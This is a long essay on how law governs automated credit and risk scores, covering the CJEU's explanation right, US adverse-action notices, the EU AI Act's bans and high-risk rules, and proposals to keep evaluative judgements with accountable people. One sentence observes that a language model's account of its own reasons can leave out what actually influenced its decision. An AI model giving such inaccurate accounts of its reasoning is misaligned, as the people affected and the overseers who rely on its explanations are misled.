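The explanation she would receive has become more useful since the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little about how it had reached this result, except that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

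A Viennese court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the CJEU held that this amounts to a genuine right to an explanation. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

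The bank could do this for the applicant who scored 540. In the earlier example, 30% of defaulters had missed two payments, compared with 10% of borrowers who repaid. If the missed payments are independent of the other facts in her file, then without them her estimated chance of default would fall from 14% to about 4%, and her score would rise to about 578. The bank's limit is 10%, so it could truthfully tell her that it would have lent to her if she had not missed those two payments. She could then point out that she was in hospital at the time.

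This explanation does not justify the 10% limit or the choice to predict default instead of hardship, and she might object to either. The court required the firm to explain how it had used her data to reach the result. An accurate account of a harsh rule would satisfy that requirement, even if it told her only which fact counted against her and not why the bank thinks it should count so much.

The standard is also demanding because the words "actually applied" require something like what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the stated reasons are the real ones. A bank that lets a language model decide and then sends out the model's account of its reasons could breach this standard without knowing it, because such accounts can leave out what influenced the decision.

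Firms can no longer refuse access to information just by claiming a trade secret. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to withhold its formula, including the weights and comparison groups, from a woman who could not get a car loan. In the Austrian case, the CJEU ruled out a national law that generally denied access wherever it would reveal a business secret. A firm that claims secrecy has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a better compromise than the one in *Loomis*, where nobody outside the company had to examine the weights.

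In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require a lender that refuses someone to give the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must name the factors that mattered, such as "missed payments" or "length of residence", and not just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It need not explain how or why those factors counted against her. One official method for choosing the reasons is to find the factors on which she fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another compares her with all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and both notices would be correct.

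If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a further notice. The notice includes the score and a statement that the credit agency "did not make the decision" and cannot explain it. After the SCHUFA ruling, that statement might well be false in the EU.

These American duties have the advantage of applying whether a person or a machine refused the applicant. She can learn why she was turned down without anyone first having to establish how much the loan officer thought about the file. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by giving people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision with serious effects on them, even if a human made the decision.

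### What the AI Act bans and what it supervises

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some kinds of scoring outright. Article 5(1)(c) covers the "evaluation or classification" of people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, when the resulting social score leads to bad treatment. The ban applies only if the treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

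The ban covers classification as well as evaluation, so a firm can't avoid it by using a neutral label. Whether the ban applies depends on where the data came from and what happens to the person. Under the Commission's guidelines, ordinary credit scoring falls outside the ban if lenders use relevant financial information and obey consumer law. A landlord or employer who rejects people because of how they repay loans comes closer to breaching the ban, since missed card payments belong to a different part of life from rent or work. Whether the contexts are "unrelated" is partly a value judgement that someone will have to make case by case.

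Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. According to the Act's introductory text, people should be judged on what they have actually done. It lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify a prediction on their own.

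This ban also does not follow the distinction between description and evaluation. "People who live in this street and have debts are arrested twice as often" may be an accurate description, but the Act forbids the police to use AI to turn it into a risk assessment of one resident when they have nothing else to base the assessment on. The legislators evidently thought that some true probabilities were the wrong grounds for suspecting someone. American policymakers who objected to insurers' use of credit data took a similar view.

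What "solely" excludes is less clear for tools that predict reoffending. Under the GDPR's definition, using a person's criminal record to predict their behaviour is itself profiling, so almost every reoffending score rests on profiling. The Act nevertheless permits tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on that basis. The most natural reading is that a person must also assess verified facts about an offence. A probation service that used OxRec alongside an interview and a conviction would probably meet this condition, but one that filled in the form from a database before anyone had committed a crime would not.

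Most lending and justice tools fall into the Act's high-risk category, which allows a system but imposes duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, AI that assesses the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement, and AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Annex III puts creditworthiness evaluations and credit scores in the same category. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, even though "likely fraud" is a far more damaging label than "14% of similar borrowers default". The exception has practical reasons, since banks have to look for fraud, but it means the more evaluative output can carry fewer duties.

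Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares for an assessment someone else will make. The Act's examples include sorting documents, polishing a text and translating a file. But a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is only preparatory.

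For a loan file, the exemption stops applying roughly where a machine starts to draw conclusions about the person. Software that copies payment dates from bank statements into a table may qualify, but software that uses the same statements to estimate whether the applicant has a steady job is profiling her and does not qualify. The table and the estimate are both descriptive in Robbins's sense. A language model that summarises the file falls somewhere between these cases. If the bank asks for the summary to judge her reliability, and the model selects facts for that purpose, the bank would have trouble calling this a merely clerical task.

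Firms have more time to prepare than the Act originally allowed. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the plan to start the duties for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. An amending law with these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, a date also given in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The delay does not affect the bans on social scoring and crime prediction, which have applied since February 2025.

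### Whether a score is a fact or an opinion

The law can treat a score as a decision because of its effects without settling whether the score states a fact or expresses an opinion. If it states a fact and is false, the person it describes can ask for a correction, whereas freedom of expression may protect a score that expresses an opinion.

In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a credit agency's assessment of a company's creditworthiness as an opinion. The company had objected to the assessment, but the court considered it a value judgement, protected as long as the underlying facts were right. In 2020 the same court took a similar view of Yelp, a review website whose software sorted customers' reviews into those it recommended and those it did not. The operator of some gyms complained that the sorting distorted their ratings. The court considered the sorting to be Yelp's own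 opinion, even though software had done it.

American courts have reached similar results for published ratings. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's claim against Moody's, a rating agency that had called the district's financial outlook "negative" without being hired to rate its bonds. The judges thought the phrase was too vague to prove false. In 2007 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a case against Avvo, a website that scores lawyers out of ten. The score depended on how much weight Avvo chose to give experience, awards and other facts, so it was Avvo's opinion of the lawyers even though a computer calculated it.

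The protection is weaker when a rating goes only to paying customers. In 2009 a judge in New York refused to give agencies the usual protection for ratings they had supplied to a small group of investors. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the credit agency had told five subscribers that a building firm had filed for bankruptcy, when one of the firm's former employees had. The US Supreme Court allowed the firm to recover damages without meeting the strict standard that protects statements on public matters. Most consumer credit scores are also supplied privately. But whether a firm has filed for bankruptcy is a matter of fact, so the case is little help to someone who objects only to her score.

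The view that the score is an opinion has some merit, since an equally accurate model might have put the applicant's risk at 8% instead of 14%. The agency chose which characteristics to use when comparing her with other people, much as Avvo chose its weights. But only that choice resembles an opinion, because once the agency has made it, later defaults can show whether the 14% is right. Moody's "negative" could not be tested in this way.

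How much the classification helps her depends on what she thinks is wrong.

| Her complaint | If the score is a fact | If the score is an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| One of the missed payments was somebody else's | The agency corrects the record and recalculates | The same |
| Only 9% of similar borrowers really default | She can seek a correction if she can prove it | She cannot have the score corrected as false |
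| A 14% risk should not count as "poor" | There is no false fact to correct | The agency may keep its view |

The first complaint succeeds whether or not the score is treated as a fact, and it is the most useful in practice. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American consumer can dispute the accuracy or completeness of any item in her file, and the agency must investigate. In the EU, the CJEU describes access to one's data partly as a means of finding errors and having them corrected. Treating the score as a fact adds only the second complaint, which a consumer can hardly pursue alone because the lender holds the evidence. A regulator who could inspect the lender's records might be better able to pursue it.

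Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities extend the right to rectification to the profile itself as well as the data behind it. In their example, a clinic's software places a man in the group most likely to get heart disease. If he never becomes ill, the classification was not necessarily wrong, because it concerned only a likelihood. He may still add his own statement to the record. If the loan applicant added a note that she missed the payments while in hospital, it could affect the decision if a person read it, but not if software made the decision using only the score.

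The law can also treat an accurate statement as harmful if it is misleading enough. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed him as a "potential match" for a name on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. A name match is almost purely descriptive, but a car dealer who sees the word "terrorist" is unlikely to ask how the names were compared. TransUnion argued before the US Supreme Court that its alerts were at most misleading, not literally false. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the court held that people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue, because the harm to them was close enough to defamation.

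Article 7 of the EU's 2016 directive on police and criminal justice data requires member states to have authorities distinguish, as far as possible, personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. A conviction is a fact, while a probation officer's impression that a man is unstable is a personal assessment. OxRec's estimate that he has a 36% chance of reoffending within two years fits neither category well, because it is calculated from facts but depends on choices people made about the model. A probation service could still follow the spirit of the rule by recording the percentage with the data and method behind it, and entering "medium risk" separately under the name of someone prepared to defend that label.

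## Rules that would keep evaluation in human hands

A probation service can choose to record "medium risk" under the name of someone prepared to defend that judgement, and a rule could require it to. Existing law mostly regulates how people use a score, or whether a person takes part in the decision, so it leaves many of the evaluations inside these systems to vendors. Five stricter rules would each keep some of those evaluations with people who can answer for them.

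| Rule | Who has to comply | How an inspector could check | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluative labels | Vendors | Read the screens and reports | Rename "high risk" as "category 4" |
| Probabilities with error ranges and no recommendations | Vendors and the organisations that use their software | Compare predictions with later outcomes | Report what most judges or lenders do in such cases |
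| Cut-offs and error costs set and published by an accountable body | That body and whoever applies its cut-off | Compare decisions with the published figure | Derive the cut-off from a statistical formula and deny that it involves a judgement |
| Only rules written by people, where the criteria must be stated | Organisations and their programmers | Read the rules and run test cases | Learn the weights from data, then write them down as rules |
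| No prediction at all for certain decisions | Organisations | Examine what the software learned from | Train it to copy past officials instead |

The applicant who scored 540 and the 22-year-old shoplifter show what each rule would change. The applicant's bank labels her a "poor risk" and refuses her a loan because her chance of default is 14%, above its 10% limit. The shoplifter scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, and his county's matrix recommends weekly meetings and an ankle monitor. Suppose the county's pretrial service, which prepares reports for bail hearings, finds that police rearrested 35% of earlier defendants with his score (105 of 300) before their trials.

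### Banning the labels

Under a ban on evaluative labels, the applicant's file would show "band D" or just "540" instead of "poor". If software refuses everyone below 550, it would still refuse her. The ban could help her only if an officer reads the file and the word "poor" would have put him off. It would do even less for the defendant, because the Public Safety Assessment already reports numbers. In a county that used COMPAS, the ban would remove the label "high" but leave the decile score of 8.

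A vendor can comply by renaming "high risk" as "category 4". If the staff manual still tells people to treat category 4 as they treated "high risk", the new name will soon sound just as bad, much as "fat" acquired its tone among the teenagers in Blackburn's example. An inspector might detect this from judges' decisions, though not from the screens alone. Defendants just above and just below the cutoff for category 4 are almost equally risky. If judges detain 58% of those just above it and 31% of those just below, the category is affecting their decisions more than the difference in risk can explain. The inspector could compare that gap with the gap before the vendor changed the name.

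### Numbers without advice

A stricter rule would limit the output to a probability, the outcome it refers to, the number of cases behind it and an error range, with no recommendation. The loan officer would learn that 28 of 200 similar borrowers defaulted, so the true rate is plausibly between 9% and 19%. The judge would learn that police rearrested 105 of 300 similar defendants, which gives a range of about 30% to 40%.

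The bank could then write "refuse anyone above 10%" in its staff manual. The applicant would get the same refusal, but from a person she could explain her hospital stay to. Or the bank could let each officer set the limit. If one accepts risks up to 10% and another up to 20%, whether she gets the loan depends on who opens her file.

The defendant would no longer get an ankle monitor by default, which is probably good for him. Defendants with low scores might do worse, because judges could no longer point to a recommendation to justify leniency, as they could in Kentucky.

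The error range covers only the chance variation in a sample of 200 or 300 cases. It would not have revealed that the Dutch probation software had swapped two of OxRec's formulas, and it doesn't account for how heavily police patrol the young man's street. A narrow range could even make a badly chosen number look more trustworthy.

A vendor could also restore the advice by presenting it as a fact, such as "84% of judges in this state order monitoring at this score". The sentence is purely descriptive, but a nervous judge may well follow it. Because its wording doesn't break the rule, an inspector would have to test whether including it changes decisions.

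### Setting the cut-off in public

A rule could require the bank to publish its cut-off and the reason for it: the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, because a default costs it nine times what it earns on a repaid loan. The applicant would still be turned down, but she or a regulator could object that the calculation leaves out what a default costs the borrower. A regulator with the power to set the cost ratio could also raise or lower the cut-off.

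The county would have to state the probability at which monitoring starts. If it chose 35%, then by the lender's formula it would be treating an arrest that the monitor would have prevented as about 1.9 times as bad as monitoring someone needlessly. Residents would then know the ratio and could argue about whether it is too high or too low.

Pennsylvania had such an argument over sentencing after its legislature ordered the sentencing commission in 2010 to adopt a risk tool. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was the fifth version published for comment. The tool gave each offender up to 18 points, and the previous version had counted 10 or more as high risk.

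Students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool at the Commission's request. They found that 48% of the people predicted to reoffend did not, and recommended starting "high risk" at 12 points. The Commission replied that this finding covered only one kind of accuracy, since the tool had correctly identified 77% of the people who reoffended. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed about COMPAS in much the same way. In the Commission's table for these figures, half of the sample counted as high risk, about three times the share that a threshold of 10 would have flagged, so neither percentage described the people judges would have seen flagged.

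The Commission originally set its thresholds one standard deviation above and below the average score, which put roughly 16% of offenders in each outer group. It defended this method as avoiding a "political/unsystematic process" of weighing false positives against false negatives. But a standard deviation measures only how spread out the scores are. Any threshold produces some balance between the two kinds of error, and using the formula fixes that balance without anyone having to defend it. The Commission nevertheless voted to set the high-risk threshold at 12 points, which cut the high-risk group to under 5%.

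The Commission also published what would happen if the tool ignored sex. The share of women rated high risk would rise from 7.9% to 14.0%. Men would lose a point, but the thresholds would drop by the same amount, so their ratings would not change. The Commission kept sex in the tool for that reason. Someone who thinks a court should never consider a person's sex may still disagree, but they can see both the decision and the reasons for it.

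The state's bar association opposed the tool and suggested that judges did not need to see the risk rating if the purpose was to get them more information. The Commission agreed and dropped the labels, along with a planned summary that would have shown judges the factors, the reoffending rate for each score and the tool's accuracy. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, which campaigned against the tool, the judge now sees only a note to seek "additional information", and the note is the same for high and low scores. According to the Pennsylvania Code, about 18% of offenders count as low risk and 4% as high risk, so roughly four notes in five should concern someone with a low score.

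Replacing the label with a note goes further than renaming a category, since the note doesn't tell the judge which way to lean. But the change also removed the useful description. Pennsylvania's tool would therefore satisfy a ban on evaluative labels but fail a rule that judges must receive probabilities.

The Commission adopted the tool by seven votes to two, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). It took effect in July 2020, and judges have largely ignored it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes this to differing county customs about presentence reports, poor communication with judges, and the changes the Commission had made in response to resistance. It also found that even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. The Commission's own first analysis found no effect on sentencing. Opponents may reasonably count that as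 a victory. It is discouraging for anyone who hoped that open deliberation would produce a better tool, because the compromise that got the tool adopted also helped to make it useless.

The federal government set a cut-off with less public argument. Its prisons use a tool called PATTERN to estimate each prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the estimate affects who can receive benefits under the First Step Act of 2018. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System Update* describes early changes to PATTERN that followed comments from outside groups. A later department report says that in April 2022 the Attorney General moved the boundaries between PATTERN's risk bands to reduce racial disparities and make more prisoners eligible. Here a named official made the value judgement and gave reasons for it. Moving the boundaries could not correct the estimates themselves,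 and the same report found that PATTERN still misjudged the risk of some racial and ethnic groups relative to white prisoners.

### Writing the criteria by hand

The fourth rule would bar learned models from decisions whose criteria an organisation ought to be able to state, but would allow software that applies rules written by people. This is close to Robbins's view. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation: applying written rules, copying officials' past judgements, and learning from data which facts predict an outcome. The fourth rule would allow only the first kind for these decisions.

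The bank might write a rule refusing anyone who missed two payments in the past two years, unless illness was the cause and they have since repaid. Our applicant would get her loan, and she could have worked that out before applying. The county might require monitors only for people charged with violence, in which case the shoplifter wouldn't have to wear one. If it instead required them for anyone arrested with another charge pending, he would. Written rules wouldn't guarantee lenience for either of them, but both could read the rule and argue against it.

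The loss of accuracy may be small. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand did about as well as machine learning on a range of tasks. It also cites a finding that a model with only two facts about a defendant nearly matched COMPAS. But that model's weights still came from data. A vendor could derive weights the same way, round them to whole numbers and call the result a written rule, which is roughly how the Public Safety Assessment came about. An inspector would therefore need to ask for the reasons behind each number as well as the numbers.

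Written rules can also be hard to follow or unfair. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of overlapping rules can be more than anyone can keep in mind. In their example, a rule that denies a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave, even if nobody intended that.

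The rationing of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States is a stronger example in favour of written categories. Officials put older people ahead of younger ones because age predicted death. They put healthcare workers near the front partly because of their exposure and partly, according to Wang and colleagues, because they deserved priority. A model that ranked everyone by the risk of dying would have ignored what people deserved. The categories were also simple enough for people to debate them and guess when their turn would come.

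### Banning the prediction

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter rule than the others, because they object to the descriptive output itself when it determines what happens to someone. They use the term "predictive optimization" for software that uses machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals, when people use the predictions to make decisions about those individuals. In their draft, they call such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify each system before using it, whereas critics now have to prove harm afterwards. A legislature could turn this presumption into a ban for chosen uses.

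To make the case intuitive, the paper describes an imaginary state that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, parents can't plan because nobody knows who will qualify, and those who pass start to drive carelessly. The story is effective, but its consequences are invented, so it illustrates the argument more than it supports it.

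The argument is that these systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, because of seven recurring flaws. COMPAS and the hospital software had some of these flaws, such as a target that doesn't match the aim and errors that fall unequally on different groups. Data from elsewhere can also mislead. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's original data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention.

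Another flaw is that people adapt to the score. A proposed American system for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients expected to live longest after a transplant. It failed partly because it would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their kidneys, since they would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed while they were young. Borrowers also adapt, for instance by opening store cards that raise their scores without making them more likely to repay, and publishing a cut-off would presumably encourage this. Finally, a proper appeals process can cost as much as automation saves.

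Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for all seven flaws. They found concrete evidence of six for COMPAS, but of only one for Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to approve loans. The evidence of Upstart's other flaws was partial or indirect. They attribute such gaps to secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible, but the case against pretrial prediction is still much better documented than the case against credit scoring.

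Their own tests also support treating credit scores and rearrest scores differently. They would demand more justification from governments than from firms, more where people have no alternative, and more for burdens than for opportunities. A loan applicant can try another lender, but a defendant faces a single court, which can jail him. A legislature could therefore consistently ban rearrest scores at bail hearings and still allow credit scores.

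The main disagreement is about how often a good prediction is enough for a good decision. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that it often is, and compared such cases to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case of this kind. Bail is not one, because a defendant's chance of missing court depends partly on whether the court sends him a reminder. If a score assumes no reminder, the judge can't use it to choose between ordering a monitor and sending a text message.

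Kleinberg and colleagues' main example was hip and knee replacement. Some patients die within a year of the operation, too soon to benefit much from it. Giving the riskiest tenth of operations to other patients would avoid 10,512 futile ones and delay 38,533 for people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that the model would be wrong about nearly four patients for each one it got right. But a patient given a 21% chance of dying hasn't received a wrong prediction if she lives. Whether 21% is high enough to delay her operation depends on how bad the delay would be, and she might be the best judge of that.

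There are other alternatives to making predictions about individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes Shirali and colleagues' simple mathematical model of aid, in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole groups only if inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. If that holds for courts, a county that wants defendants to turn up might do better to offer free bus travel to everyone in a poor district than to score them all. For scarce goods like college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everybody who meets a minimum standard, but they doubt that lotteries would suit bail.

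The paper's four authors have since joined Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in arguing that such systems should be judged by whether they improve outcomes instead of by their accuracy. That seems a better test than a presumption about the whole category, because a trial like the one in Dane County can show whether a particular system passes. The Dane County tool would have failed, because it made no measurable difference to outcomes.

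Under a ban, the judge would hear about our defendant's charge, his record and the missed hearing, but see no score. She would still guess how likely he was to be arrested again, and nobody could check her guess. He might gain from this, as defendants with his score did in Dane County when the commissioner did not see the assessment. If the ban covered lending too, the bank would have to use written categories or its officers' judgement instead.

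A vendor could escape Wang and colleagues' definition by training its software on judges' past detention decisions instead of on rearrests. The software would then copy old judgements and predict no future outcome. Robbins would object to this software because its output would be an evaluation that no person had made, but he could accept "35% of similar defendants were rearrested". So a rule against prediction and a rule against evaluative outputs would each permit what the other forbids. Wang and colleagues don't claim that everything outside their definition is legitimate, but a legislator who adopted only their definition would fail to cover software that copies judges' decisions.

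### Letting machines evaluate under audit

Every rule that gives people more to decide makes decisions slower. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and an officer spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 250 hours, or about seven full-time officers. Sending officers only the 200 closest cases would cut that to 50 hours. In a bail court with forty hearings in a morning, five more minutes per hearing adds over three hours, and some people may spend another night in jail because the judge didn't reach their cases that day.

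Decisions would also vary more from one officer or judge to the next, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "noise". Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency can make bias less harmful. This is a fair point about borrowers, who can apply again elsewhere, but it does little to help a defendant assigned to a prejudiced judge.

These drawbacks are the best reason to consider the opposite policy of letting machines evaluate but auditing them closely. The bank's software could print "poor risk, decline" if its credit director had signed the standard behind those words. An auditor could then test the software on a thousand versions of the same file, which wouldn't work with a loan officer, who would notice the repetition. Even Wang and colleagues acknowledge that formal systems make discrimination easier to see, and that the investigation of COMPAS gave people a new view of racism in criminal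 justice.

An audited "decline" with a real right of appeal might serve our applicant better than a percentage alone. The auditor could discover that the software ignores hospital stays, and the director would have to change the standard or defend it. This assumes that the audits take place and that somebody independent pays for them. OxRec's formulas were wrong for more than seven years, even though the public service using them had good reason to check.

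Audits suit lending because the bank can state what a correct refusal is. An auditor of the county's software could confirm that it had added up the young man's points correctly and followed the matrix, and could compare the 35% figure with later arrests. But she could not establish from test files that a 22-year-old shoplifter ought to wear an ankle monitor. The county's officials would still have to defend that judgement themselves, whether or not they let the software print the recommendation.
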